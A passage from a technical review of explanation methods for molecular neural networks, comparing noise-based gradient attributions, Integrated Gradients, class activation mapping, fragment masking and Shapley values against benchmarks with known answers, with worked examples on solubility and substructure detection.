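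One possible reason is that the noise was small. Akita and colleagues added it to the atoms' learned embeddings, but they do not report how far apart those embeddings are. In an embedding of 16 numbers, for example, noise with σ = 0.15 has a typical length of 0.6. If the embeddings' entries have a standard deviation of about 1, two atom types are typically about 5.7 apart, so a noisy atom would stay close to the original. SmoothGrad would then give nearly the same result as the plain gradient, which fits the scores. The same σ would disturb a one-hot encoding more, because two types are only 1.41 apart.

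BayesGrad's gain is better explained by its averaging over uncertain weights than by its avoiding unreal atoms. The plain gradient also avoids unreal atoms, yet BayesGrad beat it by 0.038. BayesGrad also more than halved the spread between models, as expected if it averages out the chance effects of training on a particular 1,000 compounds. The methods differed little when the network was trained on all the data, although Akita and colleagues compared only one network there and warned that the differences were partly random. They did not test a version of SmoothGrad that randomly replaces atoms with other real atoms, which they would have needed to isolate the effect of unreal atoms.

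The scores also measure faithfulness only indirectly, through agreement with the rule that produced the labels. A network trained on 65 examples of pyridine may have learned a different rule. If it relied on only the nitrogen and its two neighbours, for instance, a faithful attribution would leave out the other three ring atoms and score lower. Averaging over thinned networks may even improve the score by hiding a quirk of the full network that a user would want to know about. Akita and colleagues do not report how accurately the 30 small-data networks predicted pyridine, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the networks rather than the attributions.

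They also applied BayesGrad to two real tasks. Of the toxicity labels, their networks best predicted damage to the membrane potential of mitochondria. For this label, BayesGrad highlighted an acidic OH group in Tyrphostin 9. Earlier laboratory work had found that the compound stops disrupting mitochondria when a methyl group blocks this OH. For 1,127 compounds with measured solubility, they multiplied the gradient by the input to get a signed score. The score was positive for amine groups, which help a compound dissolve, and negative for benzene rings, which hinder it. These selected examples agree with known chemistry, so they show that the maps are plausible, but there was no comparison with the other methods.

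### Lengths cannot cancel

The SmoothGrad in this experiment differs from the original. Smilkov and colleagues averaged the signed derivatives and treated absolute values as a choice about how to display the result. Akita and colleagues took the length of each atom's gradient at every noisy copy and averaged the lengths. Signed derivatives of +3 and −3 average to 0, but their lengths average to 3. More generally, for a random gradient G,

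E[‖G‖²] = ‖E[G]‖² + the total variance of G's entries

Averaging over more samples makes the score more repeatable but doesn't remove the variance's contribution to it.

In the worked example with the three-type atom, the gradient of the simple model f is (2, 0, 1), with length 2.24. Adding the five-cycle ripple, which changes no output for a real atom, raises the length at type 1 to 3.74. Signed averaging with σ = 0.15 removes the ripple and brings the length back to 2.24. Averaging the lengths instead gives 3.04, so about half of the error remains.

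The same applies to averaging over weights. Suppose that half the sampled networks behave like g, with a hump of +3 between the real atoms, and the other half have a hump of −3. Their gradients at type 1 are (−1, 3, 4) and (5, −3, −2). The signed average is (2, 0, 1), which is exactly the gradient of f, although no sampled network has that gradient. The average length of the networks' gradients is 5.63, about two and a half times the length of f's gradient. Averaging signed gradients over networks can therefore cancel behaviour between real inputs, provided that this behaviour varies from network to network.

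If every sampled network has the same hump of +3, even the signed average is wrong. BayesGrad evaluates every gradient at a real molecule, but each derivative still gives the effect of a tiny step towards a vector that doesn't encode one, and sampling weights doesn't change the direction of that step. Thinned versions of a single trained network share most of their weights, so they probably behave similarly between real atoms, and averaging them may cancel little of the error.

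Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that signed averaging over weights has a clear meaning:

E[∇f(x; W)] = ∇E[f(x; W)]

For almost every input, the average of the sampled networks' gradients is the gradient of their average prediction. The same holds for Integrated Gradients. This saves a lot of memory, because software can explain the sampled networks one at a time without holding them all at once. The proof relies on the gradient being linear. Taking a length is not linear, so a BayesGrad score is not the length of the averaged model's gradient.

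Sampled explanations can provide more than an average. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) also uses percentiles. If a pixel's attribution is positive at the 5th percentile, it is positive in 95% of the sampled explanations, so a user can see which parts of a map are stable. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes a method that uses the variance of each feature's attribution to explain why a prediction is uncertain. It requires attributions that are linear in the prediction, which again rules out lengths. Bykov and colleagues grouped the sampled explanations of one picture of trousers into seven clusters, which they interpret as different strategies for reaching the same prediction. Averaging across the clusters would produce a map that may match none of them.

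Cancellation can also remove something useful. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested attributions by replacing the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, retraining the network from scratch, and measuring how far its accuracy fell. A good ranking should lower accuracy more than a random one. On three large image datasets, SmoothGrad with signed averaging did no better than a random ranking and worse than a single plain gradient. Squaring the derivatives before averaging them did far better than either. Squaring a single gradient helped only slightly, so the gain came from combining squaring with averaging. Hooker and colleagues could not explain this, but they noticed that for many images the average gradient was much smaller than the size of the individual gradients would suggest.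 If an important pixel's derivative changes sign depending on its surroundings, signed averaging would cancel its score.

The lengths in the pyridine experiment may therefore have ranked atoms better than signed averages would have, though nobody has repeated Hooker and colleagues' comparison on those molecules. We also have more reason to distrust the variance that lengths and squares retain when inputs are discrete. A related method, VarGrad, uses only the variance of the noisy gradients, and it did about as well as squaring in the image tests. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* proves that VarGrad's result depends only on how the gradient changes around the input, not on the gradient at the input itself. For the three-type atom, VarGrad gives every entry a score of 0 under f and, with σ = 0.15, 0.81 under g. Neither result distinguishes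 the types, and the scores differ only because f and g behave differently at unreal atoms.

### NoiseGrad and FusionGrad

BayesGrad needs a network that was trained with dropout. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, removed this requirement by adding noise to the weights of a trained network. They observed that input noise at 10 to 20% of the input range is large enough to change many of a network's classifications. They conjectured that SmoothGrad works partly because some noisy copies of the input land near the decision boundary, where the output changes most steeply. Adding noise to the weights moves the boundary instead, and in some of the noisy networks it passes close to the unchanged input.

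NoiseGrad multiplies every weight by its own random number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. It computes the attribution with the perturbed network, repeats this with fresh noise, and averages:

NoiseGrad(x) = (1/M) × Σⱼ ∇ₓf(x; W · ηⱼ), where ηⱼ ~ N(1, σ²I)

About 25 to 50 samples are enough. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input, with roughly half the usual noise level for each and ten samples of each. In the framework of Zhou and colleagues, SmoothGrad smooths the network as a function of its input, NoiseGrad as a function of its weights, and FusionGrad does both.

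To set σ for the weights, Bykov and colleagues increase it until the network has lost about 5% of its advantage over guessing. One of their networks classified ten digits with 98.5% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, so its target is about 94%. Across several architectures, the maps tended to improve up to this point and then get worse as the perturbed networks lost their ability to classify. These networks are deliberately more varied than samples from a posterior would be, so the method is not just a version of BayesGrad that needs less computation.

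For their main test, they pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs, so that the background carried no information about the label. The results are averages over 256 images:

| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Instability (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
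| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

Localisation is the share of the top-ranked pixels that fall within a box around the digit. Faithfulness is the correlation, over repeated trials, between the total attribution of 32 pixels and the change in the output when those pixels are blacked out. Instability is the largest change in the map under small changes to the image. Sparseness is higher when a few pixels hold most of the attribution.

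Stability improves by far the most, but a method can be stable without being faithful. Faithfulness rises by only 0.029 from the plain gradient to FusionGrad, while scores for individual images have a standard deviation of about 0.15. On ImageNet photographs, NoiseGrad and SmoothGrad scored almost the same on localisation (0.685 and 0.688) and faithfulness (0.034 and 0.033), and only FusionGrad did clearly better. NoiseGrad is also slower, because a network usually has many more weights than inputs. With plain gradients on a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, it took about 7.5 times as long as SmoothGrad.

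All of these tests used images. Bykov and colleagues named language and time series as future work, but published uses up to 2026 appear to be limited to images and similar gridded data. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate science, evaluates NoiseGrad among other methods. Molecular networks with random weights are still used, as in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026), which argues that their ensemble effect makes predictions more robust when data are sparse or noisy. Akita and colleagues claimed the same advantage for BayesGrad's attributions.

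NoiseGrad's rule for choosing σ assumes classes of similar size, but in the pyridine data a network that always answers "no" is right 93.5% of the time. Accuracy would therefore hardly reflect the damage done by the noise, and choosing σ would require a measure such as the area under the ROC curve.

Noise on the weights can also bring back the unreal atoms, because the embedding table consists of weights. If nitrogen's row is (0.7, 0.4) and the random factors are 1.1 and 0.9, the network receives (0.77, 0.36), just as if SmoothGrad had added (0.07, −0.04) to the embedding. The only difference is that every nitrogen in the molecule shifts in the same way, whereas SmoothGrad moves each one separately. Dropout applied directly to the atom vectors has a similar effect, since it sets some of their entries to zero, although the network has seen such vectors in training. Setting the noise to zero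 for the embedding table would keep the atoms real, and would be one way to follow Bykov and colleagues' suggestion of trying different noise levels for different layers.

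## Molecular benchmarks with known answers

The pyridine test used one substructure and one type of network, and it added noise to learned embeddings. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compared seven attribution methods across several substructures and four types of network. Its version of SmoothGrad added noise directly to one-hot vectors, which strengthens the objection about unreal atoms.

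### The 2020 benchmark

Like Akita and colleagues, they labelled real molecules using their own rules, so they knew which atoms determined each label. One task was to detect a benzene ring. The others required two or three groups at once: a fluoride and a carbonyl (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen), an unbranched alkane chain and a carbonyl, or an amine, an ether and a benzene ring. The fluoride–carbonyl data contained four sets of 1,200 molecules, with both groups, only the fluoride, only the carbonyl, or neither. Without this balance, a network could score well by detecting just one group.

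Another task was to predict how a compound divides between water and octanol, as calculated by a formula that adds up a fixed weight for each type of atom, so the weights are the correct attribution. The benchmark also includes three tasks on artificial graphs that are not molecules.

The four types of network differ in how atoms exchange information. A graph convolutional network (GCN) builds its messages from the atoms' vectors alone, and a message-passing neural network (MPNN) also uses the bonds. Graph Nets add a vector for the whole molecule. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

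For each combination of network type, attribution method and task, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tried 195 hyperparameter configurations. They then judged the attributions from the best-predicting 10%, about 20 configurations, all of which scored above 95% on the prediction task.

They used four criteria:

| Criterion | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Match between the attribution and the known atoms | CAM and IG highest |
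| Consistency | Variation in accuracy among the best configurations | CAM and IG varied least |
| Faithfulness | Whether attributions get worse as the network does | CAM best with shuffled labels, CAM and IG best with a misleading correlation |
| Stability | Change in accuracy after small edits to the molecule | Near zero on average for all methods, with CAM varying least |

For the classification tasks, accuracy is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of the atoms' scores. It equals the chance that a random atom from the target substructure scores higher than a random atom outside it.

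Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used "faithfulness" in a narrower sense than the rest of the literature. They damaged the training data to different degrees and checked whether attribution accuracy fell along with prediction accuracy. In one experiment, they shuffled a growing share of the labels. For GCNs on the benzene task, CAM's accuracy closely followed the network's, but that of gradient times input did not. In the other experiment, the label depended on one substructure, P, but a growing share of the training molecules with P also contained a second one, Q. Networks trained on such data came to detect the combination, so a faithful attribution should also highlight Q, even though the label doesn't depend on it.

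Class activation mapping (CAM), the overall winner, is very simple. It requires a network that adds up the atoms' final vectors hᵥ and multiplies the sum by a list of weights w to get its output. The output is then a sum over atoms:

F = w · Σᵥ hᵥ + b = Σᵥ (w · hᵥ) + b

CAM gives atom v the score w · hᵥ. It needs no gradient or baseline, and it runs the network only on the actual molecule, so the network never receives unreal atoms. But an atom's final vector hᵥ also contains information about its neighbours, so CAM may credit an atom near the one that mattered.

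Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues recommend CAM with a GCN. They recommend IG where the network's design rules out CAM, followed by GradCAM, which is related to gradient times input but uses the network's internal vectors instead of its inputs. Attention weights performed poorly as attributions.

### SmoothGrad on one-hot atoms and bonds

SmoothGrad does not appear in these recommendations, even though Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues chose its settings, σ = 0.15 and 100 samples, to maximise the accuracy of its attributions on the benzene task. They found no settings that did better, and badly chosen ones lowered the accuracy. Such tuning requires the correct attributions, which a chemist with a toxicity model doesn't have.

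Their version averages gradient times input rather than the gradient alone, and it multiplies each noisy gradient by the noisy input. This has a side effect. Writing F̃ for the smoothed model, Stein's lemma gives the expected score of entry i as

E[(xᵢ + εᵢ) × ∂F(x + ε)/∂xᵢ] = xᵢ × ∂F̃(x)/∂xᵢ + σ² × ∂²F̃(x)/∂xᵢ²

The first term is gradient times input for the smoothed model. The second term arises because the same noise enters both factors, and taking more samples does not remove it. It depends on how sharply the smoothed model curves around the real atom, and it can be nonzero even where xᵢ = 0. A carbon's score therefore includes contributions from the entries for nitrogen, oxygen and every other atom type. With σ = 0.15, each contribution is only 0.0225 times the curvature, but an atom has one for every type in the encoding. For the model g in the worked example, these contributions lower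 the atom's score from −1 to about −1.4.

The cleanest test of the noise is to compare SmoothGrad with gradient times input, because the two methods differ only in the noise. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues drew no conclusion about that pair. Their main result, that CAM and IG did best, is weaker evidence against noise because those methods differ from SmoothGrad in several ways. IG came second even though it also evaluates the network on unreal atoms.

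### Training the network on the baseline

IG had an advantage over SmoothGrad because the networks' training inputs had included IG's baseline. This baseline was a "null graph", a copy of the molecule with the same pattern of bonds but every atom and bond marked "unspecified". Sundararajan and colleagues had instead used a baseline with all of the molecule's features set to zero, which was not among their network's training inputs.

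Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues took 20% of the positive molecules, added their null graphs to the training data, and labelled each null graph positive or negative at random with equal probability. If the network gives a null graph a probability p of being positive, its average loss on such examples is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the output for a null graph towards "no evidence either way". By completeness, if the network then gives the real molecule a probability of 0.98, the attributions for that probability sum to about 0.48, the part of the prediction that the atom and bond types account for. The random labels also help with the ring in the benzene task. A null graph still contains a ring of six atoms, and the network learns that the shape alone should not count.

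An "unspecified" atom is no more real than a carbon with noise added, so an input can be meaningful to a network without being real, but the network must have learned its meaning in training. The null graphs provide this only at the start of the path. Halfway along, every atom is half unspecified and half itself, which the network has not seen. The results also don't prove that the trained baseline made IG accurate. IG copes better than a plain gradient with outputs that have levelled off, which could explain its lead equally well.

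If a network were prepared for SmoothGrad in the same way, by adding noise to the atoms during training and keeping the labels unchanged, all the scores would come closer to zero the better the network learned to ignore the noise. It would learn to treat a noisy carbon as carbon. Each entry of SmoothGrad (in its original form) equals the average of the output times the noise, divided by σ², and this average is zero if the output is the same for every noisy copy. Null graphs don't have this problem because their correct output differs from that of the molecule, and IG divides this difference among the atoms.

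### Networks with weights set by hand

Like the pyridine test, the 2020 benchmark does not show whether the networks learned the intended rule. In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to such benchmarks in general.

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, removed this uncertainty by setting the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand instead of training them. Each network detects one chemical motif, such as a particular chain of atoms. None of the motifs contains a ring, because standard message passing cannot reliably recognise rings. They tested each network on molecules with its motif and on more than five million without it, and found no errors.

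Each message in these networks is the product of three factors, one for the sending atom, one for the receiving atom and one for the bond, so the message is zero if any factor is zero. To detect a nitrogen with at least four carbon neighbours, for example, the network adds up the messages a nitrogen receives from carbons over single bonds, subtracts 3, and replaces any negative result with zero. A nitrogen with three such neighbours gets 0 and one with four gets 1. Later layers combine these features into larger pieces of the motif, and the final output is 1 if the whole motif is present and 0 otherwise.

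Matuszek and colleagues tested seven attribution methods, though SmoothGrad was not one of them. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 14 networks for the four methods most relevant here:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.500 |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.989 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.999 |

The first two methods fail completely because the output is flat at a real molecule, so every derivative is zero. With a different final step, which takes the maximum over atoms and doesn't level off at 1, both score about 0.97. IG starts from all-zero features, where the output is 0, and passes through the region where the output rises. An all-zero atom can't send or receive messages in these networks, so the baseline does represent an absent atom. For 11 of the 14 motifs, IG ranked every motif atom above every other atom in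 all the test molecules.

SmoothGrad would probably do better here than the plain gradient, because noise that lowers an entry below 1 can move the input off the flat region. But since the gradient is zero at the real molecule, SmoothGrad's scores would come entirely from how the network behaves on inputs that don't represent real atoms.

### How IG credited an irrelevant carbon

Matuszek and colleagues could trace IG's remaining errors through the weights. One motif includes a nitrogen attached to three carbon chains. In one test molecule, this nitrogen also carries a fourth carbon, a methyl group outside the motif. IG scored the methyl carbon higher than two atoms of the motif.

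Along IG's path, every entry is scaled by the same α. Each message is a product of three factors, so it is scaled by α³, and the feature for a nitrogen with four carbon neighbours becomes

max(0, 4α³ − 3)

This feature is zero until α reaches about 0.91 and then climbs to 1. During the climb, slightly increasing the methyl carbon's entry raises the feature, which raises the final output through the later layers. The carbon's gradient jumps at about α = 0.96 and peaks near 0.98, and IG adds this gradient to the carbon's score.

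Yet the methyl group makes no difference to the prediction. When it is present, one part of the network detects a nitrogen with four carbon neighbours. When it is absent, another part detects a nitrogen with three. The output is 1 in both cases, which is correct. Scaling only the methyl carbon to a value between absent and present produces an input that matches no real molecule, and the output wrongly drops to 0. The partial methyl switches off the part that detects three neighbours but is too weak to activate the part that detects four.

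This type of error affected about 15% of the molecules with that motif. For another motif, a ring carbon outside the motif scored higher than the motif's NH₂ group, even though scaling that carbon alone from zero to full strength never changed the prediction.

### Two networks, one set of predictions

A single motif can have many correct detectors. Matuszek and colleagues built a one-layer detector and a six-layer detector for a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to another atom. The six-layer detector also computes a feature that is active for every atom with a neighbour, and uses it to carry the relevant information from layer to layer. Every atom in a connected molecule has a neighbour, so this changes no prediction for a real molecule.

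The attributions differ between the two networks. IG separated the motif perfectly from the rest of the molecule in all 9,999 test molecules for the one-layer network, but in only 7.6% of them for the six-layer network, where some of the credit spread to neighbouring atoms. The six-layer network's attribution maps still had an average AUROC of 0.97, so they were blurred but useful. The two networks are a chemical counterpart to the models f and g, which also agree on every real input.

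Sundararajan and colleagues required an attribution method to give the same result for any two networks that compute the same function, an axiom called implementation invariance. IG satisfies this axiom, but the axiom applies only to networks with equal outputs for all numerical inputs. It doesn't cover the two networks in this example because their outputs differ when the inputs are not one-hot. For discrete data, a user would want a stronger guarantee that covers any two networks with equal outputs for all valid discrete inputs. Neither IG nor SmoothGrad provides this.

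A map that includes the neighbouring atoms is a poor guide for a chemist who wants to know which atoms could be replaced without changing the prediction. It is faithful to the mechanism in the sense that the six-layer network does compute with those atoms' features.

Matuszek and colleagues make no claim about how often trained networks fail like this. Their networks have unusually sharp thresholds, and they designed the six-layer one to cause trouble. They also built a detector for fluorine and carbonyl groups with a more standard type of layer. On that detector, IG's mean AUROC was only 0.71, and none of its maps were perfect. Part of the reason is that they happened to give oxygen an all-zero embedding, which is identical to the baseline, so oxygen gets no credit.

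In the 2020 benchmark, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues noticed that attributions became less accurate late in training, even without overfitting, and that the timing was unrelated to how well the network predicted unseen molecules. Either changes in the network's behaviour between real inputs or a gradual shift to relying on different atoms would produce this pattern.

### Noise on atomic positions

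Everything so far concerns atom types. Many networks also take each atom's position in three-dimensional space as input, and positions are continuous. A carbon that moves by 0.02 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) is still a carbon, and the molecule is still physically possible. Atoms constantly make such movements because bonds vibrate.

The gradient with respect to position also has a physical meaning. If the network predicts a molecule's energy E, then −∂E/∂r is the force on an atom at position r. SmoothGrad on the positions would estimate the negative of the average force over slightly distorted versions of the molecule.

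The noise still has to be small. If each coordinate gets independent noise with σ = 0.04 ångströms, the length of a carbon–carbon single bond typically changes by 0.04 × √2, or about 0.06 ångströms. This is close to the bond's natural vibration of about 0.05 ångströms at room temperature. At σ = 0.15 the typical change is 0.21 ångströms, or 14% of the bond's length. Changing a bond of ordinary stiffness that much takes about 25 times the thermal energy (kT) at room temperature, so such a molecule is possible in principle but very rare. The usual SmoothGrad setting therefore does not carry over directly to coordinates.

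Researchers already use positional noise for training, in a technique called coordinate denoising. They take molecules in their stable shapes, add a small Gaussian displacement ε to the coordinates, and train a network to predict ε from the distorted structure r̃. The best possible prediction is

E[ε | r̃] = −σ² × ∇ log q(r̃)

where q is the distribution of the distorted structures. In thermal equilibrium, the probability of a structure is proportional to exp(−E/kT), so the gradient of its logarithm is the force divided by kT. To the extent that q resembles this distribution, a network that predicts the noise has learned the forces that pull the atoms back, up to a constant factor. The resemblance is only approximate, since Gaussian noise is the same in all directions, while a real molecule resists stretching a bond much more than it resists twisting around one.

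As with null graphs, the model learns what the noisy inputs mean through training. Here physics determines the correct answer for every atomic position, but it gives none for an atom that is nine tenths carbon and one tenth nitrogen. Positional noise doesn't solve the problem for atom types, because the gradient with respect to a nitrogen's position describes what would happen if the nitrogen moved, not if it were a carbon.

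### Noise-based attribution in chemistry today

Several later comparisons on molecules leave SmoothGrad out. *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (Rao, Zheng and Yang, 2021) built on the code of the 2020 benchmark but tested six other methods. Gradient times input and IG generally did best, including on toxicity data where dozens of substructures can cause the same effect. Most methods failed on pairs of similar molecules with very different activity. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues compared eight methods, none of them SmoothGrad.

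It still appears in the literature, however. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph neural networks in general, describes it alongside gradient times input and IG, and *A Perspective on Explanations of Molecular Prediction Models* (2023) lists it among the widely used gradient-based approaches.

Gaussian noise is also used in a related method, Gradient SHAP, which runs IG from many baselines and averages the results. The usual way to generate the baselines is to add a little Gaussian noise to a vector of zeros. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* (Mahindran, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies Gradient SHAP to networks that predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. The networks represent each atom of the drug by a one-hot encoding of its type.

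The noise is therefore added to the baseline b rather than to the molecule x. At a fraction α of the way from b to x, the input is αx + (1 − α)b, so the noise shrinks steadily and vanishes at x. The points in between still don't represent real atoms, but this is also true of IG without noise.

Mahindran and colleagues compared Gradient SHAP with IG, gradient times input and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals. They took the top-scoring half of the atoms under each method, then divided the number chosen by all four methods by the number chosen by at least one. This ratio averaged 0.15 for kinases and 0.16 for G-protein-coupled receptors, two large families of drug targets. Four halves chosen independently at random would give about 0.07, so the methods agree more than they would by chance, but not by much.

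They also checked the shared atoms against crystal structures. For kinases, all four methods selected nearly 76% of the drug atoms within 2 ångströms of the binding pocket, but only 15% of those within 3 ångströms. For the receptors, the shares were 33% and 15%. The networks had no information about how the drug sits in the pocket, so the concentration at the closest contacts suggests the shared atoms are chemically meaningful. Because the result pools four methods, it doesn't show whether the noisy baselines made Gradient SHAP better than IG with a baseline of zeros.

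## Explaining solubility predictions by removing fragments or comparing real molecules

To find out why a network predicts that a molecule will dissolve poorly, a chemist can remove or replace part of the molecule and run the network again. Neither approach needs noise or a gradient. Solubility in water is good for comparing such methods because chemists know the main trends. Polar groups such as hydroxyl (an oxygen with a hydrogen) help a molecule dissolve, while carbon chains and rings hinder it. Models usually predict the base-10 logarithm of solubility in moles per litre, so a difference of 1 means a tenfold difference in solubility.

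The running example is a molecule from *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Its ring of six carbons carries a hydroxyl, a methyl group (one carbon) and an isopropyl group (three carbons), the same groups as in menthol. The molecule has 11 atoms, not counting hydrogens.

### Masking one group at a time

Wu and colleagues' method, substructure mask explanation (SME), works like this:

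1. Divide the molecule into groups that chemists recognise. SME can cut it at bonds that chemists know how to form (the BRICS rules), separate the ring core from the side chains, or pick out 33 common functional groups.
2. Predict the solubility Y of the intact molecule.
3. Mask one group and predict again, which gives Y′.
4. Score the group as Y − Y′.

Wu and colleagues trained ten graph neural networks on ESOL, a standard collection of about 1,100 measured solubilities, and averaged their predictions. The averaged predictions explained 93% of the variance in the test data. In the example molecule, the hydroxyl raised the predicted solubility and the carbon groups lowered it, with groups that had more carbons lowering it more. The methyl scored −0.533. These scores are plausible, as BayesGrad's solubility maps were, but Wu and colleagues also checked them against the model.

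They replaced the methyl with 17 other groups and predicted the solubility of each new molecule. These are all complete molecules, and the gradient of g failed this kind of check in the three-type example. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the groups' average SME scores. Of the 14 groups with a higher average score than methyl, 13 raised the predicted solubility, and two of the three with a lower score reduced it. The check used averages over the whole dataset, so it supports the general trends more than the scores for any one molecule.

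Masking single groups, like taking the plain gradient, fails when the output has levelled off. In a molecule with three groups that cause mutations, Wu and colleagues' mutation model gave one of them, an amino group, a score of only 0.003, because the other two were enough to keep the prediction close to 1. To address this, they also mask random combinations of groups, up to 100 for each of two ways of dividing the molecule.

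They did not compare SME with a gradient method, arguing that gradients can explain only a single network, not an average of ten. But they could have explained the average prediction by averaging the ten networks' gradients, as Bykov and colleagues did with sampled networks.

### Shapley values for fragments

Roth (2026), in *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values*, cuts the molecule into fragments by the BRICS rules and runs the model on every subset of them. Roth then computes exact Shapley values, which average each fragment's effect over every order of adding the fragments. Drug-like molecules usually have fewer than ten fragments, so this usually takes at most 512 runs.

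To see how this differs from masking one group at a time, divide the example molecule into its hydroxyl, its isopropyl, and the ring with its methyl, and suppose that a model makes these predictions:

| Parts present | Predicted log solubility |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| Ring | −3.0 |
| Hydroxyl | −0.5 |
| Isopropyl | −2.0 |
| Ring and hydroxyl | −1.5 |
| Ring and isopropyl | −4.0 |
| Hydroxyl and isopropyl | −1.5 |
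| All three | −2.5 |

The two methods then give these scores:

| Part | Removed on its own | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxyl | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ring | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Isopropyl | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The hydroxyl raises the prediction by 1.5 when the ring is present but only 0.5 without it. Removing one part at a time counts this extra 1.0 twice, once for the hydroxyl and once for the ring, whereas the Shapley values split it between them. The Shapley values therefore sum to −1.5, the difference between the predictions for the full molecule and for no molecule.

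Roth applied the method to 1,115 molecules from the ESOL data with two models, a graph convolutional network and a random forest. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its output changes in steps and it has no useful gradient. Carbon chains and aromatic rings scored negative, and fragments with a carbonyl group scored positive. The scores also reflected that a chain of four carbons hinders solubility more than a chain of three.

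Roth also built new molecules by attaching three groups to a six-carbon ring. The sum of the groups' average Shapley values had a correlation of 0.80 with the random forest's predictions. Like Wu and colleagues' substitutions, this test compares the scores with predictions for complete molecules. The study's other two explanation methods, SHAP and GNNExplainer, are not gradient attributions. SHAP estimates Shapley values for the model's individual input features, and GNNExplainer learns which atoms and bonds a network's predictions depend on.

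### What the model receives when a group is missing

Only the last of the eight predictions above is for the actual molecule. The other seven depend on how the software represents a missing part, and each option leaves something unrealistic in the input:

| Method | Treatment of the missing group | What is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| SME | Leaves its atoms out of the network's final sum | The other atoms' vectors still contain information about the group |
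| Fragment Shapley values, graph network | Deletes its atoms and bonds | The neighbouring atom is still recorded as having its old number of bonds |
| Fragment Shapley values, random forest | Sets the features centred on its atoms to zero | Features centred on neighbouring atoms still include the group |
| Blanking atom features | Keeps its atoms but sets their features to zero | The atoms belong to no element |

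SME leaves every atom in the input, so, as with CAM, the neighbouring carbon may get some of the credit for the hydroxyl, and the hydroxyl's score may be too low. Deleting the atoms from the graph avoids this problem, but deleting the ring leaves the hydroxyl and isopropyl unconnected, and Roth states that such graphs are not valid molecules. Even with every atom deleted, the random forest predicts a log solubility of −1.06, or about 0.09 moles per litre.

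Roth tested how much this last choice matters by replacing −1.06 with 0. The scores hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two versions. However, the prediction for the empty input has the same weight in the Shapley value of every fragment in a molecule, 1/n for n fragments. In a molecule with three fragments, the change lowers all three scores by 0.35 and cannot alter their order. The test also did not cover the other partial molecules.

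Some evidence suggests that unreal inputs can affect predictions a great deal. In *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025) kept the 10% of atoms with the highest attributions and set the features of the rest to zero. An ordinary network's predictions changed by an average of more than 5 standard deviations of the measured solubilities, whichever of six explanation methods chose the atoms. Chemistry can't easily explain so large a shift, and the network was probably reacting to the zeroed features, which match no element. Musiał and colleagues warn that masked molecules are out of distribution.

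A chemist would repair the cut by filling the broken bond with a hydrogen. Removing the example's hydroxyl this way gives a real molecule. The repair works less well for a fragment on its own, since the hydroxyl would become water. Almeida and Pöhner (2026), in *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction*, note that standard chemistry software adds this hydrogen automatically. Searches for known patterns in a cut-out fragment can then match an arrangement of atoms that the original molecule did not have.

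### Matched pairs and counterfactual molecules

A matched molecular pair is two molecules that differ by a known change at a single site, such as the example molecule and its version with a hydrogen in place of the hydroxyl. If the model predicts −2.5 for the first and −4.5 for the second, the hydroxyl raises the prediction by 2.0 compared with a hydrogen. Masking gave 1.5 in the invented numbers above, but the 2.0 is the difference between the model's predictions for two real molecules. The value depends on the replacement, so swapping the hydroxyl for a chlorine would give a different one.

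A 2026 method called WISP automates such swaps for single atoms. According to *MolLedger* (Ji, 2026), WISP replaces each atom with hydrogen or one of 11 other elements wherever the result is a valid molecule, and averages the changes in the prediction. This corresponds to averaging over real atom types in the three-type example. However, bonding rules limit which replacements are possible. The ring carbon that carries the methyl has three neighbours, for instance, so it can become a nitrogen but not an oxygen. In one of Ji's molecules, the only valid replacement for an oxygen in a ring was sulfur. The liver could break down the new ring just as easily, so the comparison did not show why the original ring mattered.

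Counterfactual explanations start from the prediction instead, and look for the smallest change to the molecule that would alter it. Wellawatte, Seshadri and White developed a method for this called MMACE, which *A Perspective on Explanations of Molecular Prediction Models* describes:

1. Write the molecule as a string in SELFIES, a notation in which every string stands for a valid molecule.
2. Change the string at random many times to produce similar molecules.
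3. Run the model on all of them.
4. Keep those with a different predicted class or, for a quantity such as solubility, a prediction that is higher or lower by a chosen amount.
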